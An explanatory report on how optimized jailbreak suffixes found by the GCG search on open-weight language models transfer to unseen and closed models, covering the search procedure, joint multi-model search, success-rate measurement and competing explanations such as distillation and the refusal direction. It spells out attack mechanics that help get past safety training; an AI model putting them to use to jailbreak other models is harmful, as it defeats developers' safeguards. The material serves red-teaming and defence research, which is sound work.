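# Making Optimized Jailbreak Prompts Transfer to Unseen Language Models: Methods and Evidence

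## What searched jailbreak prompts are and what transfer means

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People write many of these prompts by hand. A computer can also search for them by starting from an arbitrary string, changing it a little at a time, and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The usual search needs access to the model's internals, so researchers run it on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of the resulting prompts also work on models that weren't used in the search, including commercial ones. Researchers call this transfer. It happens often enough to worry developers, but it also fails often, and a small literature studies how to make it more dependable.

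### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on a huge body of writing, much of it from the web and some of it abusive or dangerous. Developers then train the model to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it sample requests paired with good replies, including refusals. In preference-based training, they collect people's judgements of which replies are better, fit a second model to those judgements, and use its scores to train the first. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, treat models trained in these two ways separately in their experiments because the two kinds differ greatly in how well they resist searched prompts.

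Safety training makes harmful answers less likely without necessarily removing the model's ability to give them. Zou, Wang and colleagues cite a conjecture that any such training leaves a model open to adversarial prompting, and they consider their own results consistent with it (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023).

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. It groups handwritten jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some use the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by assigning it a role to play. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but that safety training probably never covered, such as a cipher or a rare language. Many handwritten jailbreaks are in circulation,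 and *TAO-Attack* (2026) cites a collection by Shen and colleagues of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts found in the wild. A second language model can also write jailbreak prompts and revise them after each refusal.

A searched prompt keeps the original request and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a search selects because they improve a numerical score. Nobody has to invent a story or a disguise. The suffix mostly looks like gibberish, although Zou and colleagues noticed readable fragments in some of theirs, including one that seemed to be a request for roughly the opening words the search was trying to produce.

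### Tokens, tokenizers and access

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Different model families often have different tokenizers. A finished suffix is given to another model as ordinary text, so that model may split it into quite different tokens from those the search chose. Zou and colleagues saw suffixes work on other models despite this. Different vocabularies also make it harder to search on two models at once, because a score for "token number 512" refers to different text in each model. Meade and colleagues left some pairs of models out of their experiments for this reason.

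The attacks that are possible depend on how much of a model the attacker can see. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, defines three levels of access. With black-box access, the attacker sends text and reads the reply. Gray-box access adds a few signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access covers the parameters, the architecture and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. NIST also counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access. Taken strictly, that definition would exclude most downloadable models, but NIST describes open-weight models as offering ready white-box access, and the jailbreak literature follows this looser usage.

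The source model, or surrogate, is the model the search runs on. An unseen model is one that the search didn't use and that someone later tries the finished prompt on.

### How the GCG search works

Most methods in this field descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG remains the standard reference point. In October 2026, Najmuldeen and Mousavi chose it for their tests in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* as the most representative attack of its type.

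GCG scores a suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply with a target string, an affirmative opening that repeats the request. Scoring the harmfulness of the full answer would be slow and give no gradient to follow. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that a model that begins by accepting a request tends to carry on and answer it. The target repeats the request because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a search for a bare "Sure" could settle on a suffix that changes the subject, such as one that gets the model to say "Sure" and tell a joke.

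Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the target string. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum:

L(s) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, s, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

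The loss is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target. Suppose the request is to describe a teapot, the target is "Teapots hold tea", and each word is one token. With some suffix, the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. The second token contributes more than half of the loss. If a change to the suffix raises that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 without changing the others, the joint probability doubles to 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.61.

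The remaining task is to find a suffix with a low loss, but there are too many to try them all. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives more than 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token suffixes. Even testing every single-token change to one suffix would take about 300,000 runs of the model per step. GCG reduces the number of runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position of the suffix. One calculation yields an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token went there.
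2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token replacements from these shortlists.
4. Run the model on each candidate in the batch and compute its loss exactly.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix, and start again.

The fourth step is needed because the gradient estimates are poor. A gradient describes how the loss changes when an input moves by a tiny amount, but replacing a token is a much larger change, and the resulting loss may bear little relation to the gradient's estimate. The procedure therefore uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and an exact calculation of the loss to choose among them. In the published procedure, the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if it is slightly worse, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

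None of these parts was new. The only difference from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, is that GCG considers replacements at every position, while AutoPrompt first picks one position and tests replacements only there. This made a large difference on a test that required the model to output a given string word for word. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on the open-weight model Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. These results don't measure transfer, because the prompts were tested on the same models they were optimized on.

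The same loop can optimize one suffix for many requests by summing the losses and gradients across them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on those before it. Joint search sums over several models, either instead of or in addition to several requests. They reported that suffixes from a joint search transferred to commercial chatbots.

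The loss is only a stand-in for what an attacker wants. Najmuldeen and Mousavi recently examined how closely the two are related. They modified two Llama models so that an answer could come from an intermediate layer or from the full network, and attacked each version separately. In both models, attacks on deeper versions reached a lower loss. On one set of requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 4% at the shallowest exit to 28% at full depth in the model based on Llama 3, but only from 36% to 44% in the one based on Llama 2. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each set had 50 requests and the versions also differed in capability. It does fit the general experience that a lower loss helps by an amount that varies a good deal with the model.

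### From images to text

Transfer was known long before chatbots. Researchers working on image classifiers found that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier misread it, and that an image altered to fool one classifier often fooled others. In the usual attack, as NIST describes it, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to that model to craft an altered image, and then submits the image to the target system.

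Searching for an adversarial image is easier than searching for an adversarial prompt. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps and arrive at a valid image. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them gradually in the same way. The model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, and Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack a model by adjusting those numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers generally don't match any token, so an attacker can't enter them as text in a public chatbot.

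An altered image has to look unaltered, or the demonstration proves little, but a jailbreak suffix can be conspicuous because no added text should make a harmful answer acceptable. Before GCG, there was only scattered evidence of transfer between language models. Zou and colleagues mention prompts built on a small version of GPT-2 that worked on a larger one, and a study in which about half of a set of three-token prompts found on GPT-2 also worked on a later OpenAI model. Attacks on chatbots with safety training had mostly failed even on the source model.

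### Three meanings of transfer

Papers use the word "transfer" for at least three different things, and a success in one sense is no evidence of success in another.

One kind of transfer is to new requests on the same model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls this intra-model transfer; others call a suffix that transfers this way universal. This transfer can be strong. Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat the success rate dropped only from 88% to 84%. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they had been searched for but worked on different ones.

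This report covers inter-model transfer, which means using a finished prompt unchanged on an unseen model, with no further search on that model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the system used to construct the attack L₀ and the system under test L. An attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same and a transfer attack if they differ.

A single experiment can test both kinds of transfer at once. Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on unseen models with 388 requests that were not used in the search. Meade and colleagues tested transfer across models with the same requests they had used in the search. Their test is easier to pass in that respect, so this difference does not explain its lower success rates where they occur.

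In the last sense of transfer, a suffix found in one search becomes the starting point for another. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) search on one model for a suffix that makes a general affirmative first token likely, then continue on a second model with a target specific to the request. Starting from a suffix found on Mistral-Instruct, they reached a 28.9% success rate on held-out requests for Llama-2-chat, against 19.5% for plain GCG with the same total number of steps. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) uses a similar method within one model, called *self-transfer*, in which suffixes found for simple requests start the search on harder ones. This raised the success rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B from 50% to 100%. Both results concern how quickly and how often a search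 succeeds. Because both methods search on the model under attack, neither result shows whether a finished prompt would work on a model that nobody can search.

### Why it matters whether prompts transfer

GCG cannot run on a closed model because the company that hosts it does not give out gradients. Withholding gradients protects the model much less if prompts found on other models also work on it. NIST concludes that transfer makes open-weight models a feasible route to attacks on systems that offer only an interface. Meade and colleagues observe that universal transfer would let a relatively small amount of computing produce attacks that work on both open and proprietary models.

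People who test defences also care about transfer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an evaluation of defences, assumes an attacker with black-box access and so excludes white-box searches on the target. It does include prompts found by such searches on a surrogate, because anyone could send those to the target. Passing such a test is stronger evidence of robustness if prompts usually transfer. If they usually don't, the model may have withstood them only because they were optimized on a different model, and a direct search on it might still succeed.

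Closed models are hard to use for this kind of test anyway. Meade and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models but don't rely on them, because the company may have patched the models against known suffixes and may run filters or hidden instructions that outsiders can't see. Patching is a concrete concern because Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their suffixes before publishing, and expected the published examples to stop working.

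### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests that a model answers harmfully under attack. For a given suffix s, Ball and colleagues define it as

ASR(s) = (number of requests that s jailbreaks) / (number of requests tried with s)

Measuring an attack's success requires deciding which answers count as harmful. Early work often searched the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counted the attack as a success if it found none. Later studies mostly use another language model, called the judge, to assess the reply. Ball and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time, but judges' errors vary from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each give harmful answers half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.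 The judge's mistakes are mostly missed harms on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. They suspect that nonsense suffixes are especially prone to false alarms, since a confused model may produce a rambling reply that looks like compliance.

ASR also counts requests the model would have answered without the suffix. If a model answers 30 of 100 test requests without the suffix and 45 with it, its ASR is 45%, but the suffix accounts for only 15 points. Meade and colleagues report this difference as ΔASR, with negative values set to zero. The correction can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues report that on one widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the rate with no attack ranged from 31% for a Llama 2 model to 52% for Vicuna-7B, in part because many of the requests were harmless.

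Success rates also depend on how many attempts each request gets. Under any-of-k success, a request counts as broken if at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 98% when p = 0.01 and k = 392. A paper by Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had drawn 392 replies per request and kept the best-scoring one, while GCG got only one. They also sampled replies to plain requests, with no jailbreak, from a smaller Llama 2 model. With 50 tries each at a high setting for randomness, 83% of the requests produced at least one reply that the judge scored as a success. These were the same 160 requests, and the harmless ones among them account for part of that figure.

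Converting an any-of-k ASR to a single-attempt ASR requires knowing how success is spread over the requests, so no simple correction exists. For example, a suffix that always works on 20 of 100 requests and never on the rest has a single-attempt ASR of 20%, and so does a suffix that works on every request one time in five. With ten attempts per request, the first suffix still has an ASR of 20%, while the second reaches 89%.

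Papers often report any-of-k counts under other names. In the row of their transfer results labeled "Ensemble", Zou and colleagues tried up to four finished suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. For Google's PaLM-2 they also checked eight replies per attempt, so each request had up to 32 chances. Many later papers use "ensemble" to mean joint search, in which one suffix is optimized against several source models and may be tried only once on the unseen model.

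## Why a prompt found on one model can work on another

A suffix search uses only its source model's loss, so a suffix that also works on an unseen model must exploit a weakness the two models share. Researchers have suggested that one model may have learned from the other's replies, or that both may refuse by a similar internal mechanism. They have also suggested that the models may represent text similarly, or just respond to it similarly.

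### The distillation conjecture

Zou and colleagues offered the earliest explanation when they introduced GCG. They ran much of their search on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT. Training one model to imitate another in this way is called distillation, and earlier work on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be why their suffixes worked so well against OpenAI's models. They were also wary of drawing strong conclusions from the low success rates on Claude 2, because Vicuna had not been trained on Claude's replies.

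The results fit the conjecture only loosely. For each closed model, the reported figure is for the better of two suffixes found by searching on Vicuna models. That suffix worked on 34% of requests to GPT-3.5, which Vicuna imitates, and on under 3% of requests to the first Claude model, as one would expect. But it also worked on 32% of requests to Google's PaLM-2, which Vicuna doesn't imitate. PaLM-2 gave eight replies to each request, which accounts for some of this success, though nobody can say how much.

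Zou and colleagues proposed making similar distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models to see whether the success rate improved, which they called an ultimate test. They reported that source models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs gave the best average success across a set of closed models. But the conjecture predicts a gain on Claude in particular, so an average over several targets can't settle it.

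### The refusal direction

Even if the conjecture is right, it leaves open what the shared weakness is. Ball and colleagues looked for it in the models' activations, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token at each layer. Their work builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues about the *refusal direction*. To compute this direction, one averages the activations at the last token over many harmful requests, does the same for harmless requests, and subtracts:

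v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues found that adding v to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting v makes it refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues use the layer where this intervention changes the model's behaviour most.

Write a for the activation that a request produces on its own and a′ for the activation that the same request produces with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

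- Refusal connectivity is a · v, the extent to which the request alone points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, the amount by which the suffix reduces this.
- Orthogonal shift is the size of the change from a to a′ once the part along v has been left out.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose v = (1, 0), a request has the activation (4, 1), and a suffix changes this to (1, 3). The refusal connectivity is 4. The suffix push is 4 − 1 = 3, and the orthogonal shift, the change in the second entry, is 2.

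Ball and colleagues first published their study in October 2025 and later revised it with many more suffixes for two of the models. In the revised version, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Pairing each suffix with the 99 requests it wasn't searched for gave 990,000 observations per model. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from measured factors while giving each request and each suffix its own baseline, so that a few very easy requests or very potent suffixes don't distort the estimates. They also fitted two smaller regressions, with 9,900 observations each, one for suffixes found on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, and one for the reverse.

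| Searched on → tried on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Marginal R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 0.688 |
| Vicuna (13B), same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 0.495 |
| Llama 2 (7B), same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), same model | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 0.354 |
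| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) | 0.040 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a factor rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen, the fitted model gives a typical suffix on a typical request about a 3% chance of success. Raising the suffix push by one standard deviation, with everything else at its average, increases that to about 39%. The same change on Llama 3.2 increases the probability from 0.14% to 0.41%. Marginal R² is the share of variation that the measured factors explain without the baselines. By this measure, the three factors explain most of the variation on Qwen but rather little of it on Llama 3.2.

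Suffix push has the most consistent effect, with a clearly positive coefficient in every case except transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift is less consistent. Its coefficient was positive for all four models in the first version of the paper, but it is negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 in the revision, which uses more data and a better regression. This makes orthogonal shift a weak explanation for transfer.

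How similar two requests are in meaning matters little to how well a suffix found for one works on the other. Similarity of meaning alone gave a marginal R² of at most 0.048, and adding it to the other three factors raised their marginal R² by at most 0.016.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. Suffixes strong enough to overcome firm refusals may work more easily on a weaker model. But Qwen's own suffixes also succeed more often on Qwen than Llama 3.2's do on Llama 3.2, and a more vulnerable target would produce the same asymmetry. Ball and colleagues attribute the lack of significant effects in transfer to Llama 3.2 to the very small number of successes there.

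### Does pushing away from refusal cause success?

A regression can't show that the push makes a suffix succeed, so Ball and colleagues also tried some interventions. They had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways and found that wordings pointing less along the refusal direction were only slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to recast a request as a hypothetical scenario, a well-known handwritten jailbreak that could have helped for reasons unrelated to the refusal direction.

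Another experiment changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. Either change could raise the success rate on Llama 3.2 from about 1.4% to at most 2.7%, but giving the new terms too much weight lowered the rate below its starting point. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the rewording, because the requests stayed the same. The evidence is still thin, since the experiment used 20 requests and one small model, and the gain for orthogonal shift was from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts.

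None of these interventions tested transfer to a different model. The refusal direction explains how a suffix works inside one model, and each model has its own direction. Although the activations of this Qwen model and this Llama model have the same number of entries, the two models learned their representations separately, so Qwen's direction need not mean anything in Llama. Explaining transfer between models also requires assuming that text that pushes one model away from refusal tends to do the same to another. The regression from Llama 3.2 to Qwen is consistent with this assumption, but it doesn't show why the assumption would hold or for which models.

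### Similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave ten replies to each of the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1. Sampling ten replies was useful because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

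A jailbreak's strength here is the average of its ten scores on the source model. The jailbreak counts as successful on the target model if at least one of its ten scores there is 0.5 or higher.

Measuring the similarity of two models is harder, because one can't compare their activations entry by entry. Angell and colleagues instead gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts that the model represents most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour relations found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. For example, suppose we list only three neighbours, and the prompts closest to a question about baking bread are about pizza, cake and yeast in one model and pizza, cake and ovens in the other. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity for that prompt is 0.5.

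For every pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicts its success on the other. Their score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't predict success at all, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. No pair of highly similar models had a low score, but pairs with low similarity had scores ranging from low to high. So similar representations seem to be enough to make two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but they aren't necessary.

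Some features of the design make this result less conclusive than it looks from the large numbers. The score measures how prompts rank, not how many succeed, so a target on which very few prompts work can still get a high score. Angell and colleagues took the representations from four fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, which inflates the result somewhat. Most of the 33 strategies are readable tricks such as role play, ciphers and odd formatting rules, and only two are suffixes from a GCG search, both taken from earlier work. A suffix tuned to one model may well depend more on that model's peculiarities than a role-play prompt does, and Angell and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who attribute failures of transfer to this dependence.

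### What distillation on harmless data changed

To test whether similarity between models causes transfer, Angell and colleagues deliberately increased it. They took three pairs of open models from different families and, in each pair, trained one model (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) replies to harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

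Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. It rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, between a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These are sizeable increases, given that untreated pairs rarely scored above 0.5. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher. This held for both the fixed collection of prompts and new GCG suffixes, which transferred better from the trained students than from the same models before training.

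This is close to the test that Zou and colleagues had asked for, and the result supports their conjecture. It also extends the conjecture, because Vicuna could have learned how ChatGPT refuses directly from ChatGPT's replies, whereas these student models had no such replies to learn from. Still, the experiment covered only three pairs, with one training run for each and one kind of new attack, and none of the teachers was a closed model. It shows that distillation can increase transfer, but not how much of the success of Vicuna's suffixes in 2023 came from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies. The figures for PaLM-2 suggest that something else contributed too.

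Training a student to imitate a teacher makes it both represent text and respond more like the teacher, so either change could explain the gain in transfer. Angell and colleagues attribute the gain to the representations. They acknowledge that success on the teacher didn't rise in step with measured similarity, and put this down to measuring similarity at a single layer.

### Representations or behaviour

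Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, put the weight on behaviour. Their argument starts from two networks that give the same output for every input but arrive at it differently. Let the first network compute

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second network stores the same information in a transformed form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw, which exactly undo the transformation. If someone alters the input to fool the first network, the alteration fools the second too, since the outputs are always equal. But suppose the attacker adds some numbers δ directly to the representation. This changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, and in general these are different.

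Suppose the first network's representation consists of two numbers, and it uses only the first. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and uses only the second. Adding 5 to the first stored number in each network changes the first network's output by 5 but doesn't affect the second's. In larger networks, a chance match is very unlikely. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H, or about 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions.

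Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in trained models, where text attacks transferred better than soft prompts. They optimized soft prompts, which are continuous numbers fed into a model in place of token representations, and tried them on other language models that accept vectors of the same length. The soft prompts mostly failed to increase harmful output there, even when they had worked on the source model. For text, they searched for GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, without images, and tried the suffixes on 14 others. The same attack could succeed every time on one of these models and never on another, and transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. An attack would always transfer between models that behaved identically, but real models behave only partly alike, and this account doesn't predict where they will differ.

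The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so every prompt keeps the same neighbours. Two networks that differ only by a rotation would therefore get a perfect score on Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, but an attack on the representations of one would usually fail on the other. A high score means that two models group texts in similar ways, as one would expect of models that respond to texts in similar ways. On present evidence, this similarity could be a cause of transfer or just a good indicator that the models behave alike.

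### Shared data and shared ancestry

Two models may behave alike because they learned from similar text. Zou and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for transfer to Bard and Claude, which probably differ from Vicuna in many other ways. They also mention a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that different image classifiers learn the same patterns from their data, including some that are useful for prediction but easy to disrupt.

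Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much sharing training data makes models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used small models, with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of data. Each collection had three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Every model then gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated how closely the rates of non-refusal agreed from prompt to prompt.

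Two safety-trained versions of the same pretrained model agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Most of the drop comes from changing the run, and also changing the data adds little. When the researchers repeated one run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model agreed with the original barely more than a model with a different seed did.

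The same pattern appears in the choice of attack. Among 91 handwritten templates, the one that worked best on a given model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% when only the safety training differed. But Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often broke a model from another run only about 7% less often, and a model with different data about 8% less often. Strong templates tend to be strong on every model, and the main difference between runs is which template works with which request.

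This is a reason to be cautious about explaining transfer by shared data alone, but the study tested no suffixes found by search. Its prompts came from public benchmarks, and nobody had optimized them on any of the 150 models. GCG tunes a suffix to a single training run (unless it searches on several models), so the suffix might depend more on the quirks of that run than a handwritten template does. However, Zou and colleagues report that suffixes found on the smallest Vicuna nearly always worked on the larger ones, which came from separate pretraining runs. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, which probably helped. All the models in the main comparison by Chang and colleagues also had the same architecture and safety data, so the correlation of 0.779 between models with different training data is likely higher than it would be between two companies' models.

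The evidence that shared ancestry helps jailbreaks transfer is strongest where one model descends from another. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines models fine-tuned from a common pretrained model. It trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the pretrained model's activations. The probes could predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used in their training. The useful information was mostly in the deeper layers. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the geometry of the representations largely intact. This agrees with the near-perfect correlation that Chang and colleagues found between versions of one pretrained model, and it suggests that a model built on a public one inherits many of its weaknesses.

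### From small open models to large closed ones

The evidence for these explanations is weakest for closed commercial models, which attract much of the interest in transfer. Measuring the two best predictors of transfer, suffix push and similarity of representations, requires a model's activations, which outsiders can't obtain from a closed model. They can observe whether a suffix works, but they can't tell whether it does so by pushing the model away from refusal or in some other way.

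Evidence on larger models is also limited. Ball and colleagues' only evidence on transfer between models comes from a pair with one billion and three billion parameters, and in one direction the data were too sparse to show any effect. Angell and colleagues include larger models and report that similarity and transfer are more tightly linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of their 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive releases of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so a few pairs of closely related models could produce much of an upward trend. Their models are also all text-only, and they leave other architectures, including mixtures of experts, to future work.

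Filters and patches make closed models hard to test, and they also make it hard to tell whether similar models share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface screened requests for harmful content before they reached the model, and that the API did not. If a suffix fails against a system with such a filter, its failure is not evidence that the underlying model differs from the source model. Patches against known suffixes would also make general similarity between models a weaker sign of shared weaknesses.

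Still, a developer can't rely on a model being unusual to protect it from transferred jailbreaks. In the comparison by Angell and colleagues, some pairs of models with quite different representations were vulnerable to much the same jailbreaks.

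## Searching on several source models at once

A suffix found on one model may depend on features that no other model has. Joint search is meant to avoid such suffixes by scoring every candidate on several source models and keeping one that does reasonably well on all of them. Researchers hope this suffix exploits a weakness that the source models share with unseen models. Zou and colleagues used joint search in their first GCG paper, and it remains the usual starting point for work on transfer.

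### Adding losses and gradients

Write Lⱼ(xᵢ, s) for the token-forcing loss of source model j on request xᵢ with suffix s. Joint search minimizes the sum of these losses over all the source models and all the training requests:

J(s) = Σⱼ Σᵢ Lⱼ(xᵢ, s)

Suppose there is one harmless request, two source models and two candidate suffixes.

| | Loss on model A | Loss on model B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
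| Candidate 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Candidate 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A search on model A alone picks candidate 1, which has the lower loss on that model. Joint search picks candidate 2, which has the lower sum of losses. With candidate 1, model A produces the target string with a probability of 82% and model B with a probability of 5%. Candidate 2 lowers the probability for model A to 30% but raises it for model B to 25%. The losses are negative logarithms of these probabilities, so adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A lower sum therefore means a higher probability that both models produce the target if each replies once, which is 4% for candidate 1 and 7% for candidate 2.

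A low sum doesn't guarantee a balanced suffix. A third candidate with losses of 0.1 and 2.3 would have a sum of 2.4 and beat both of the others, even though model B would produce the target only 10% of the time.

Some papers minimize the average loss instead of the sum, which ranks the candidates in the same order. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) averages the loss over three source models and reports that this helped especially against Claude and OpenAI's o1.

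In GCG, joint search changes both the shortlisting of replacement tokens and the final choice among candidates. The shortlist depends on the sum of the models' gradients, which a model with large gradients could dominate, so Zou and colleagues scale each gradient to unit length before adding them. Suppose the estimated loss changes from inserting "kettle" and "saucer" are −8 and −6 for model A, and 0 and −1 for model B. The raw sums are −8 and −7, which favours "kettle" even though it isn't expected to lower model B's loss. Scaling changes model A's estimates to −0.8 and −0.6 and leaves model B's unchanged, so the sums become −0.8 and −1.6, which favours "saucer". The final choice uses the exact losses, unscaled.

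Adding gradients requires the source models to share a tokenizer, because each entry in a gradient corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. Vicuna and Guanaco share one because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. GCG needs the shared tokenizer only to shortlist candidates. The final choice among them uses each model's loss, which is a single number however that model splits the text. In practice, though, the requirement has meant searching on closely related models.

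### The Vicuna and Guanaco experiment

Zou and colleagues ran three joint searches, all on the same 25 harmful requests. Two used the Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and differed only in their random seeds. The third added the Guanaco models of the same sizes. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run and tested all three on 388 other requests. As baselines, they tested the plain request and the request with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's".

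| Prompt | Suffixes tried per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | none | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | none | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna suffix | 1 (the better of 2) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 1 | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 1 | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
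| "Ensemble" | up to 4 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures allow eight replies for each suffix, and the others allow one.

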